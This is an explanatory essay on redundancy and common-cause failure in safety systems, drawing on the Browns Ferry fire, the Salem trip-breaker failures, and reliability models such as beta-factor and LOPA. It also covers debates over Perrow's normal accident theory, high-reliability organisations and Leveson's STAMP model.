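Before the first lightning strike, the control centre had followed a new procedure for thunderstorms, raising output in the city by 100 MW and reducing the flow on its ties so that the system could survive more losses. Within nine minutes of the strike, it lowered the voltage by 8%, which cut demand by 272 MW. During the next 19 minutes, operators disconnected 325 MW of load at three substations in Westchester. Together these measures provided nearly 600 MW of relief, slightly more than the 530 MW by which the two ties had exceeded their limits in July. All customers had power again within 47 minutes of the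 load shedding.

FERC took this as confirmation that the July blackout was mainly a failure of operation, and the evidence is fairly strong. Con Edison could not have rebuilt its transmission system in ten weeks, so better operation must explain much of the difference. But the September operators also had more margin, more colleagues in the control room and a fresh memory of what delay had led to in July. We cannot tell from the storm which of these mattered most, or how long the memory would continue to influence operators.

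Con Edison also planned to rely less on an operator's readiness to act, by installing a system that would shed load automatically if a tie became overloaded and nobody did so by hand. FERC recommended a delay long enough for the operator to try other remedies first. The relays in use in July had responded only to a fall in frequency, which happened after New York had lost all its connections to neighbouring systems. The new ones would respond to the overload, while power could still come from outside. The company accepted that some customers would lose power more often in exchange for a smaller risk of losing the whole system.

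## Shutdown equipment that fails together, from the Browns Ferry fire of 1975

Con Edison's operator had a separate button for each area he could disconnect, but the buttons were open to a common-cause failure because one master switch in the wrong position could disable them all.

Suppose a sawmill fits two emergency cords to its conveyor, each with its own switch. Both could fail independently if one switch rusted solid and the spring in the other broke the same week, but that is unlikely. A single cause could also disable both cords, such as sawdust clogging the switches or a forklift crushing the pipe that carries both sets of wires. The second cord protects workers when one switch fails on its own, but not against these shared causes.

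On 22 March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned through the cables of safety systems that engineers had intended as backups for each other. The forklift in this example causes the same kind of failure.

### A candle in the cable room

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was running two reactors at Browns Ferry at full power and building a third. They were boiling water reactors, in which water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine. Cables from the control room ran down into a cable spreading room and then through the walls to the reactors.

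Workers were resealing an opening in the wall of Unit 1's reactor building after breaking the seal to run new cables through. The plant kept the air pressure slightly lower on the reactor side, so any gap let through a draught, and the workers looked for gaps by watching a candle flame. They found a strong draught, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so they stuffed sheets of polyurethane foam into the opening and held up the candle again. The foam caught fire at about 12:20 p.m.

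The workers beat the fire with a flashlight, pushed rags into the hole and emptied extinguishers at the flames, but the draught was pulling the fire through the wall. According to the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), a bulletin to other plants, they apparently did not realise that it was spreading on the far side.

In the spreading room, the fire damaged cables only within a few feet of the hole. In the reactor building, it burned an area of about 40 by 20 feet (12 by 6 metres) packed with cables. TVA listed 1,611 cables that it knew or assumed the fire had damaged, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976). Nuclear Engineering International counts 628 of them as safety-related. The plant's safety equipment was split into two divisions so that one could take over if the other failed, but cables for both ran through the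 burned area.

As the insulation burned away, bare wires touched each other and the metal trays that held them. Pumps and valves lost their control power, and lights on the control panel gave false indications. Eleven months later, inspectors had found no fire damage to any electrical equipment except the cables. Much of the safety equipment was intact, but the operators' commands could not reach it.

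### A trip three minutes before the power failed

The shift engineer heard about the fire at 12:34. At about 12:40, the controls and instruments for the emergency cooling began to behave strangely. According to the NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*, the operator scrammed Unit 1 at 12:51 and the reactor shut down. Three minutes later, the unit lost the electrical boards that supplied its cooling systems.

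If the operator had scrammed the reactor at 12:34, he would have had 20 minutes before the boards failed instead of three, and the core would have been producing less decay heat by then. But a fire somewhere in the building may not have seemed a good enough reason to stop a reactor at full power.

At about one o'clock the valves in Unit 1's main steam lines closed, and the operators could not reopen them. Steam could no longer reach the condenser, which normally turned it back into water. The turbines that drove the feedwater pumps also lost their steam, so the reactor lost its last large supply of high-pressure water.

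The plant still had condensate booster pumps, which were part of its ordinary water supply. They could push water into the reactor only if the reactor's pressure was below about 24 times atmospheric pressure, so at 1:20 the operators opened relief valves by remote control to let steam out. The water level, normally 5.08 metres above the fuel, fell to 1.22 metres above it before the pressure was low enough for a booster pump to refill the reactor.

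At about 6 p.m. the relief valves lost the compressed air that worked them and closed. The fire had melted a soldered joint on an air line, which may be why. The pressure rose again until the booster pump could no longer supply water, leaving only the small control rod drive pumps. The operators regained control of the relief valves nearly four hours later, at 9:50 p.m. Unit 1 returned to normal shutdown cooling the next morning, at 4:30 or 9:10 (the NRC gives both times). Unit 2 had lost less equipment and had enough high-pressure water throughout.

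The fire burned for more than seven hours. Firefighters from the town of Athens arrived at 1:45, but plant staff thought using water around the cables was too risky and refused permission until about seven. The firefighters then put the fire out in 45 minutes. In its bulletin, the NRC told other plants that even an electrical fire might eventually need water.

### How close the core came to melting

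The NRC's safety evaluation concluded that adequate cooling "was always available", while an account published by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility says the fire almost led to a meltdown. There is evidence for both views.

The NRC's record of the fire lists several ways operators could have gotten water into the reactor without the booster pump. They could have borrowed control rod drive pumps from Unit 2, connected some of Unit 2's larger pumps through a crossover pipe, or used river water. They could also have restored another cooling system by installing a short piece of pipe stored nearby. But some of these measures required people to set valves by hand or fit pipes during the fire, and nobody tested how long this would have taken.

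The NRC also pointed out that the lowest water level was still 0.76 metres above the point at which additional emergency cooling systems would start. However, the fire had disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems, according to Lochbaum (2016) in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry. The margin therefore offered little reassurance for that unit.

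One fire disabled both divisions of safety equipment, but a booster pump meant for everyday operation saved the core because the fire had missed everything the pump depended on. Having a different kind of equipment with its own cables helped more than having a second safety division.

The NRC later required plants to keep the cables and equipment of backup systems at least 20 feet apart, with clear space between them, or to use barriers and other fire protection. Twenty feet is not much compared with a fire 40 feet long. The space has to be clear because other cables in it could carry the fire across.

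### Rods with nowhere to send their water

The control rods had gone in without trouble in 1975, but on 28 June 1980 many failed to insert fully at another of the plant's reactors, Browns Ferry 3. Operators were shutting it down to repair a leak in the feedwater system. They had lowered the power to 30 or 35% and, at 1:31 in the morning, scrammed the reactor by hand, which was the normal next step. All the rods on the west side of the core went in, but 76 on the east side stopped short, according to the NRC's *Failure of 76 of 185 Control Rods to Fully Insert* (1980). Lochbaum (2012) writes in *Fission Stories #107* that many of those had hardly moved.

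In this type of reactor, water under pressure drives each rod into the core. The movement pushes other water out of the drive and into the scram discharge volume, which is piping that serves as a shared tank. The NRC's *Issue 41* explains that the tank needs enough empty space to take water from all its rods at once. If it is already full, the rods cannot move properly.

Three weeks later, the NRC was "essentially confident" that water in the tank had caused the failure. It did not yet know why the water was there, but it suspected a blocked vent or drain. Each of the reactor's 185 rods had its own drive, so the failure of any one drive would have mattered little. But the drives discharged their water into a shared space, and a blockage there disabled dozens of them.

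Pressing the buttons again could not help until some of the water had drained from the tank. The operators drained it briefly and scrammed the reactor a second time. All the partly inserted rods moved further in, but 59 still stopped short, so the operators had to keep trying. The core was not damaged, and the low power gave them time. Such a failure during an emergency at full power would have been much more dangerous.

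The NRC had warned plants about problems with these tanks on 12 June, sixteen days before the failure. That summer its staff found another way the tanks could fill. Air pressure keeps the valves between the drives and the tank closed, so a complete loss of air opens them and scrams the reactor, as a fail-safe design should. The NRC's *Failure of Control Rods to Insert During a Scram at a BWR* (1980) describes how a partial loss could open the valves slightly, not enough to move the rods but enough to let water leak into the tank, which might fill in a few minutes.

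### Two seized breakers at Salem

At the Salem plant in New Jersey, the fault was at the other end of the shutdown system, where the signal arrives. Salem 1 was a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor, in which electric power holds the control rods above the core. This power passes through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one drops the rods.

On 25 February 1983, with the reactor at 12% power, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later. The NRC traced the failure to the undervoltage attachment, the device in each breaker that releases a latch when the trip signal cuts off its voltage. The latches had jammed, which the NRC's *Issue 75* attributes to excessive wear from improper maintenance.

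The same thing had happened three days earlier. On 22 February the operators tripped the reactor by hand at 20% power, and staff investigated why they had needed to. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, nobody noticed that both breakers had already failed to open on an automatic signal, although control room indications and computer data showed it. Staff restarted the reactor with both breakers still faulty. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then.

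The manual trip had hidden the problem, because once the reactor stopped, the staff had no obvious reason to look at the breakers. The button worked because it also energised a shunt trip, a separate coil that could open the same breakers without the undervoltage attachment. The automatic signal did not use this coil at that time.

The button worked at Salem because it sent the command by a route that bypassed the jammed part. It failed at Browns Ferry 3 because every scram, manual or automatic, needed room in the same tank.

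### The rule of 1984

Engineers had argued for years about an "anticipated transient without scram", in which a fairly ordinary disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater, calls for a trip but the reactor does not shut down. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, some in the 1970s put the failure rate of existing designs as high as one in a thousand reactor-years, while others put it well below one in a million. A contemporary quoted in the group's *When Never Isn’t Quite Long Enough* said that reactor manufacturers and utilities "vigorously opposed" the NRC staff's proposals. The industry's position was harder to defend after Browns Ferry 3 and Salem.

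In 1984 the NRC adopted a rule that is now section 50.62 of its regulations. The NRC staff paper recommending it, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*, proposed improving either the systems that shut a reactor down or those that limit the damage if it keeps running.

Pressurized water reactors needed separate equipment, of a different kind from the trip system, to stop the turbine and start emergency feedwater. Those from B&W and Combustion Engineering also needed a second way to cut the power that holds up the control rods. Boiling water reactors needed extra valves to release the scram air, a sufficiently powerful system for pumping in boron, which absorbs neutrons, and an automatic stop for the pumps that circulate water through the core. Slower circulation lets more steam collect in the core, which lowers the power in these reactors, unlike in the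 RBMK.

The extra air valves would not have helped at Browns Ferry 3, because the water from the rod drives would still have had nowhere to go. Injecting boron would have helped because it can shut down the reactor without the rods.

After Salem, an NRC task force proposed a second, different scram system for Westinghouse reactors too, but the 1984 rule did not require one. At a meeting of an NRC advisory committee, W. Kerr asked how the proposal fit the problem, since the task force had blamed poor maintenance and management. Staff who neglect one set of breakers may well neglect another. But the shunt trip at Salem worked, although it was in the same breakers at the same badly maintained plant. Even with bad maintenance, a different mechanism may wear out in a different way or at a different time.

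### Why a third copy adds so little

The beta-factor model provides a simple estimate of how much a backup helps. A channel is one complete path from a sensor to a shutdown command. The model divides a channel's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect all identical channels together. The proportion in the second group is β (beta).

Suppose each channel has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed, of *Q* = 1%. If two channels fail independently, both fail on 1% of 1% of demands, or 0.01%. Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures are shared. The chance that both fail is:

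$$\beta Q + [(1-\beta)Q]^2 = 0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.11\%$$

This is almost 11 times the figure for independent channels. Only a tenth of each channel's failures are shared, but those account for more than nine-tenths of the times both channels fail.

With a third identical channel, the first term stays at 0.001 and the second becomes 0.009³, which is less than one in a million. The total falls from 0.108% to 0.100%. Adding more identical channels could not bring it below 0.1%, because every channel is vulnerable to the shared cause.

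| Arrangement | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---|
| Two identical channels, no shared failures | 0.01% |
| Two identical channels, 10% shared | 0.108% |
| Three identical channels, 10% shared | 0.100% |
| One channel and one device of a different kind | 0.01% |
| Two identical channels and a different device | 0.001% |
| Two identical channels and a poor different device | 0.011% |

The different devices in the table share no failures with the channels. The ordinary one fails on 1% of demands and the poor one on 10%. Adding even the poor device helps far more than adding a third copy of a channel, although the channel fails only a tenth as often.

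However, few devices share nothing. The two divisions at Browns Ferry included different kinds of equipment, but their cables burned in the same fire. If one demand in 100,000 comes during an event that disables everything, the best arrangement in the table fails on about 0.002% of demands instead of 0.001%. Distance and fire barriers then matter as much as a different design. Designers can also reduce the shared failures directly. If they cut β from 10% to 5%, two identical channels fail together on 0.059% of demands, a much bigger improvement than adding a third channel.

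The model is crude because it treats every shared cause as disabling all the copies. A real one may disable only some, in which case a third copy helps more than it does in the model. The 10% is also an assumption. Engineers have to estimate β from failure records, and complete failures of several channels are rare.

### How often reactor trips fail

The best estimates suggest that reactor trips are reliable, despite the accidents above. In a series of studies for the NRC, engineers reviewed thousands of failure reports from US plants, dating from 1984 onward, and estimated how often each manufacturer's trip system would fail to shut down a reactor. The table combines results from the NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* and *Babcock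 & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary*. Browns Ferry has General Electric reactors.

| Design | Failures per million demands, automatic trip only | With the manual button | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse, older electronics | 22 | 5.5 | 75% |
| General Electric | 5.8 | 2.6 | 55% |
| Combustion Engineering, group 1 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 13% |
| Combustion Engineering, group 4 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 78% |
| B&W, Davis-Besse | 1.6 | 0.84 | 48% |
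| B&W, all other plants | 0.78 | 0.0087 | 99% |

Even the highest figure means about one failure in 45,000 demands. Nobody has observed that many reactor trips, so the figures are calculated from component failure rates and are uncertain. The estimate for the Westinghouse system ranges from 5.8 to 57 failures per million demands. Without the button, common-cause failures account for about 95% of the estimated failures in the Westinghouse system and 99% or more in the others, so extra copies of the same equipment would do little to reduce the remaining risk.

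The manual shutdown button adds more protection when it bypasses more equipment. In the Westinghouse system, the manual signal bypasses the two electronic cards whose joint failure is the largest single risk. In the General Electric system, the manual signal passes through many of the same relays as the automatic signal and needs the same valves to move the rods. The B&W plants other than Davis-Besse do best because their two ways of tripping the reactor also release different groups of rods. At Davis-Besse, both release all the rods, so a fault that jams the rods defeats both.

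The figures with the button also depend on how reliably the operator presses it. The General Electric, Combustion Engineering and B&W studies assume that he fails to do so only once in a hundred times. If he failed once in ten, the General Electric figure would rise only from 2.6 to about 2.9 per million, because the button cannot fix most of the remaining failures. The best B&W figure would rise about ninefold. One in a hundred seems optimistic for someone who may have only seconds to notice that an automatic trip has failed, though the operators at Salem managed it in 25 seconds.

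Plants find most faults before they need the equipment. In the B&W study, tests and routine inspections found the failures, and none were discovered during a real trip. In the Combustion Engineering study, only two failures were discovered during a real trip, and neither was a common-cause failure. About 80% of common-cause events across the industry came from ordinary wear or from parts that had drifted out of specification, and they usually weakened the parts without disabling them. In 1984, a poorly chosen seat material affected all the scram-starting valves of one type in a General Electric reactor. The NRC thinks that testing a tenth of the rods every four months helped plants catch such problems before they became catastrophic.

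All this evidence dates from after the failures at Browns Ferry 3 and Salem, when plants had repaired the faults that those failures exposed. The studies found that neither the discharge tanks nor the breakers were still the main weakness. We therefore cannot use these studies to judge how reliable trips were in the 1970s. However, 1978 estimates for General Electric reactors were 10 to 30 failures per million demands, only about two to five times as high as those in the later studies.

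An industry average can also hide one badly maintained plant. When Salem restarted in February 1983, the chance that its automatic trip would fail was probably close to 100%.

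## Independent layers of protection and the dispute over their value

When the automatic trip failed at Salem, the operators pressed a button and the reactor stopped. If the button had failed too, the plant would still have had emergency cooling and a containment building. ASNR, the French nuclear regulator, describes this arrangement, known as defence in depth, as a series of consecutive and independent layers, each ready to take over when the one before it fails.

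Nuclear engineers had long used defence in depth before the IAEA described five levels of it in 1988, according to Yllera's *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (2017). Nuclear Engineering International lists the five aims: prevent departures from normal operation, detect and control those that occur, protect the core, limit the consequences of an accident, and limit the harm from any radioactive release.

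The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that safeguards add complexity to a plant as well as protection, and that in some plants no number of them can prevent a serious accident. Engineers and social scientists have debated this ever since.

### Where the emergency stop fits

Suppose a chemical plant runs a reaction that gives off heat, and cooling water keeps it under control. The plant might have these layers.

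| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Process design | Keeps the batch small or avoids the most dangerous ingredients |
| Control | Adjusts the cooling water all the time |
| Alarm and operator | A bell rings and an operator presses the emergency stop |
| Automatic trip | Shuts off the ingredients and starts emergency cooling |
| Physical relief | A valve or bursting disc lets the pressure out |
| Emergency response | Staff fight the fire and warn the neighbours |

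The best layers of protection are those that act earliest. *Guidelines for Initiating Events and Independent Protection Layers*, from CCPS, an American centre for chemical safety, distinguishes inherent safety, which removes a hazard or greatly reduces it, from measures that interrupt an accident or limit its effects. For example, a batch that cannot overheat does not need an emergency stop. Later layers act when something has already gone badly wrong, and they can do harm themselves, as at Seveso, where the bursting disc relieved the pressure by releasing dioxin over people living nearby.

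The emergency stop comes in the middle of the layers of protection. The alarm usually sounds before the trip acts, so an operator can deal with a small problem without a full shutdown. The operator can also press the emergency stop button after a trip has failed, as at Salem.

### What makes a layer independent

A plant may have dozens of safeguards, but few count as separate layers. Primatech, a safety consultancy, says a layer must at least be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer prevents the harm when it works as designed. An independent one works regardless of what started the trouble and whether other layers have failed. An auditable one has tests and records that somebody can check.

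A safeguard may count as an independent layer of protection against one fault but not another. An emergency cooling pump on mains power can protect the batch if the ordinary cooling valve sticks, but not if a power cut stops both pumps.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) also lists access security and management of change among the core attributes. Both would have mattered at the Mitsui plant, where staff could release the interlock that was keeping the batch safe.

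Several barriers can also depend on one thing. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* gives the example of physical barriers around nuclear material, which detect or delay an intruder but all need somebody to respond. If nobody responds, adding more barriers will not stop a patient intruder.

ASNR recommends using different technologies to keep layers independent. Duplicates within a layer also need to be separated from each other, and the IAEA warns that independence between levels does not replace this separation. An emergency stop button that closes the same valve as the automatic trip can lack both independence and separation. The button helps if the trip's sensor fails, but not if the valve sticks.

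### Multiplying the layers

Chemical companies often check their safeguards with layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, which a CCPS book popularised in 2001. AIChE's *LOPA* describes it as a simplified method that takes one cause and one consequence at a time and uses estimates to the nearest factor of ten. An analyst estimates how often the cause occurs, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each independent layer fails.

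Suppose the cooling control fails once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10, the trip fails 1 time in 100, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The yearly chance of an accident is:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

The result is one accident in a million years. The company compares this with the risk it will tolerate and adds or improves a layer of protection if the risk is too high.

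Nobody can check an estimate of one accident per million reactor-years by waiting for accidents, because even a company with 1,000 of these reactors would expect only one in a thousand years. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as its input data and the assumption that the layers fail independently.

Now suppose the alarm and the trip use the same temperature sensor. If the sensor is stuck, the trip does nothing and the alarm stays silent, so the operator has nothing to respond to. If the trip fails for another reason, the alarm still works and the operator catches nine cases in ten. When the sensor causes a share *s* of the trip's failures, the yearly chance of an accident becomes:

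$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times [s + 0.1(1-s)] \times 0.01$$

| Share of trip failures caused by the sensor | Accidents per million years |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5.5 |
| 95% | 9.6 |
| All | 10 |

If the sensor causes nearly all the trip's failures, the operator adds almost no protection and accidents are about ten times as frequent, even though a diagram of the plant would still show three layers. Giving the alarm its own sensor would restore most of the protection at little cost.

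The result is worse if the cooling control also uses that sensor. A sensor stuck at a low reading would make the controller turn the cooling down, so one fault would start the accident and disable both the alarm and the trip, leaving only the relief valve. If this fault happened once in a hundred years, it alone would cause one accident in 10,000 years, a hundred times the rate originally estimated.

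Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) usually gives no credit to a layer that depends on another. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* calls this pessimistic, because a partly dependent layer still reduces the risk somewhat, but warns that assuming full independence may be too optimistic. For an emergency stop, it seems better to err on the side of pessimism, because that means buying an extra sensor, while optimism leaves the company relying on an operator who may never hear the alarm.

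### How good a trip has to be

Two international standards turn this calculation into a requirement for the automatic trip. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to chemical plants and other process industries. Both use four safety integrity levels (SILs), which correspond to the following failure probabilities for equipment that has to act only occasionally.

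| Level | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The trip in the example fails once in 100 demands, which is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If the company gave the operator no credit because of the shared sensor, the trip could fail only once in 1,000 demands to keep the accident rate at one in a million years. That rate is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and equipment that meets it costs more to build and maintain.

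A trip's reliability also depends on how often somebody tests it. Suppose it develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year and staff test it every *T* years. On average a fault stays hidden for half the time between tests, so the probability of failure on demand is roughly:

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

A trip that develops one hidden fault every 50 years and is tested every year fails once in 100 demands. If the plant tests the same trip only every five years, it fails once in 20 demands, five times as often.

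These calculations work for parts that break at random, but they are of little use for design mistakes, such as a trip set at the wrong temperature, which are present on every demand. The standards therefore also contain rules for specifying, designing and changing safety systems. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) traces most software-related accidents to a misunderstanding of what the program was supposed to do. In these cases the program did what its programmers intended, so a second copy would have done the same.

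### Holes that line up

The British psychologist James Reason gave an influential account of how accidents get past several layers of protection. He distinguished active failures, such as an operator's mistake during an emergency, from latent failures, which are weaknesses that a designer, manager or maintenance worker has left in the system, perhaps years earlier. A latent failure does no harm until other things go wrong.

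Reason's picture is usually called the Swiss cheese model. Each layer is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. At Three Mile Island, holes such as the closed feedwater valves and the misleading lamp were there before the shift began. The operators added the last one by cutting back the injection.

A company that cuts its maintenance budget weakens several layers of protection at once, although the Swiss cheese picture can suggest that the holes line up by bad luck. Suppose half of all plants are well run, and each of their three layers fails on 1% of demands. In the other half, each layer fails on 10%. The average layer fails on 5.5% of demands, so an analyst who multiplies the averages would expect all three to fail on 0.017%. The true figure is 0.050%, three times as high, and nearly all the accidents happen in the badly run plants.

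Reason's account is much better at explaining accidents than at predicting them. Investigators can nearly always find latent failures after a disaster, but they would probably also find plenty in a plant that has never had an accident. The useful advice is to find and fix these failures before they combine, starting with those that affect several layers of protection.

### Perrow's argument

Perrow had advised the Kemeny Commission on how organisations contributed to the Three Mile Island accident. He developed his argument in a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984), and later summarised it in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. The argument has four premises.

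1. Anything can fail, including equipment, designs, procedures and people.
2. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand at the time.
3. In a system with tight coupling, one failure leads to the next so fast that there is little time to intervene.
4. Safety devices add parts and connections, and therefore new ways for failures to combine.

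Perrow concluded that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent it. He called such accidents "normal" because they are a property of the system, not because they are common.

His examples clarify the difference between complexity and coupling. An assembly line is simple because a breakdown in the middle does not interact in unexpected ways with one at the end. A chemical plant is more complex because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a problem in the later stage can affect the earlier one. A dam is simple but tightly coupled. If part of it fails, the rest may follow, but the cause is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can replace one who is ill.

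Dulac and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. New York's automatic load shedding, which tripped a large generator, and NORAD's line checks, which produced false warnings, also support the premise.

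Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the risk is above zero. "Eventually" could mean ten years or a million. In 1981 Perrow did give a rate. He counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in the US nuclear industry before Three Mile Island, and expected about sixteen more in the next five years. This prediction is hard to check because near accidents are hard to count. But no US power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island, which makes the argument much less alarming.

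### Were the warnings clear only afterwards?

In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2001) challenges Perrow's theory on its best example, Three Mile Island. He argues that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, readily explain the accident. The near-accident at Davis-Besse had shown what could happen, and engineers had warned about it. In *On the Edge*, Marcus and Nichols (1999) likewise describe Three Mile Island as an exact replica of events at plants in Ohio and Switzerland, and cite research suggesting that heeding warnings could have prevented many accidents.

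Perrow knew about these warnings and had answered the objection twenty years earlier. US utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and no operator could remember them all. He argued that people know which report mattered only after an accident. Operators also had to decide whether to cut the injection before they could know what kind of leak they had. After the accident, B&W sent new instructions to keep the injection running. According to Perrow, these proved dangerous at another plant some months later, and experts revised them to be closer to the old ones.

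He also gave a good example of hindsight. US inspectors declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. Afterwards they called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company.

Hopkins has the better case on Three Mile Island, because engineers had picked out the right warning before the accident. Perrow recounts that when an engineer finally asked a manager at B&W about their memo at the water cooler, the manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting, leaving the engineer unsure which problem he meant. Nobody followed up on that answer, and having 2,000 other reports to deal with does not excuse the failure.

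But a company that had acted on this warning would still have faced the next combination of failures, possibly without warning. Hopkins explains a single accident, while Perrow's theory concerns all the accidents such a plant might have.

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that the theory applies to very few accidents, that its concepts are badly defined, and that it offers little help with policy. The first criticism is right, and Perrow largely concedes it. He says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not normal accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes. He adds that failures of single components cause far more accidents than unusual combinations of failures do.

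The second complaint also has some merit. In 1981 Perrow treated "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as the same thing, and only later separated them. The third complaint seems too harsh. Perrow advised abandoning the most dangerous systems, shrinking them, or redesigning them to be simpler and more loosely coupled, which is clear enough to act on even if governments reject it.

### Organisations that rarely fail

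Other researchers looked for organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied examples including US aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. They found that these organisations put safety first, learned from small incidents, duplicated important checks, and let low-ranking staff act in an emergency. If organisations could run complex, tightly coupled systems this well, Perrow's conclusion would be wrong.

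Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so a controller who makes a mistake has time to correct it. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. Perrow likewise says air traffic became safer partly because new rules separated the aircraft. The good record of such systems therefore fits his theory quite well.

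Dulac and colleagues also question how good the record is. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. They argue that almost any organisation still in business would meet that test. Carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities.

The research is still useful for emergency stops. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing, though not order one. The navy can give every sailor this power because an aborted landing usually does little harm, and someone could die if the sailor had to wait for an officer.

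Perrow thought this was harder in a complex, tightly coupled system. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from a centre that can see everything, but complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the trouble, who may be the only ones who understand it. New York shows this conflict, and why a local stop is safest when it doesn't shift the danger to a neighbouring system. The Long Island operator sensibly protected his own customers by cutting his tie to Con Edison, but this pushed more load onto the city's last connections.

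### Nuclear weapons as a hard test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records of US nuclear weapons. He meant it as a hard test for Perrow's theory. Lecture slides from UNESP, a Brazilian university, list reasons why high-reliability theory should have done well in this test, including that there had never been an accidental nuclear war or detonation. The military also had disciplined staff and strong reasons to be careful.

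Sagan nevertheless found a history of frightening close calls. By Perrow's account, he also found that the organisations' own interests interfered with safety: training was ineffective, people often failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they drew made things worse. In a passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that the military had been less successful than people knew but more successful than they should have expected. He thought the problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence.

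The fact that no bomb ever went off by accident is weaker evidence for the safeguards than it sounds, though defenders of the military could cite it. By 1993, both superpowers had had nuclear weapons for 44 years. If the chance of an accidental war had been 6.6% a year, the world would still have had a 1 in 20 chance of avoiding one throughout that period. The record therefore makes very high risks unlikely, but it does not distinguish a risk of 1% a year from one of 0.01%.

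The close calls do not settle the dispute either, because readers can take them as proof that the system nearly failed or that it had a layer to spare. Both readings are partly true of NORAD, where officers caught the false alarms but some of the alert measures went ahead anyway. It would help to know how many layers were left in each case and whether they were independent.

Sagan later described three ways adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure. The new guards may share a weakness with the old ones, everyone may leave the work to someone else, and managers may take more risks because they feel safer. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested these ideas in a computer simulation of a simplified security system and found support for two of the three. A simulation can show that such effects are possible, but not how large they are at a real site.

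According to Dulac and colleagues, managers decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because the joints in its booster rockets had a second rubber seal behind the first. Their confidence in the second seal was misplaced, because the failure of the first led to the failure of the second.

### Safeguards that make a system simpler

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of Dulac's co-authors, accepts much of Perrow's diagnosis. *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that she deals with the same features of complex systems but is more confident than he is that people can manage them.

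Her main objection is to the fourth premise. Extra copies and protective devices do add complexity, but Dulac and colleagues rank them among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. An engineer can instead make the system simpler by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, removing unnecessary parts, or separating processes so that trouble in one cannot reach another. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident to protect against it, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way the ship might sink.

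Leveson also thinks that both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers pay too much attention to failures. In her model, STAMP, an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within its safety limits, even if every part works as designed. When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs, they produced a false touchdown signal, as engineers knew they might. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. Neither the legs nor the software had broken, so backups of them would not have prevented the crash.

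In the STAMP model, anyone who controls a system needs a correct picture of its state. Investigators using the model would ask where the New York operator who misjudged the missing tie got his picture, which would lead them to the control room's display.

The controls can also decay. In Walkerton, Canada, 2,400 people fell ill and seven died from contaminated water after the government closed its testing laboratory. The private laboratories that replaced it did not have to report contamination to the responsible ministries, so officials lost the information they needed to step in.

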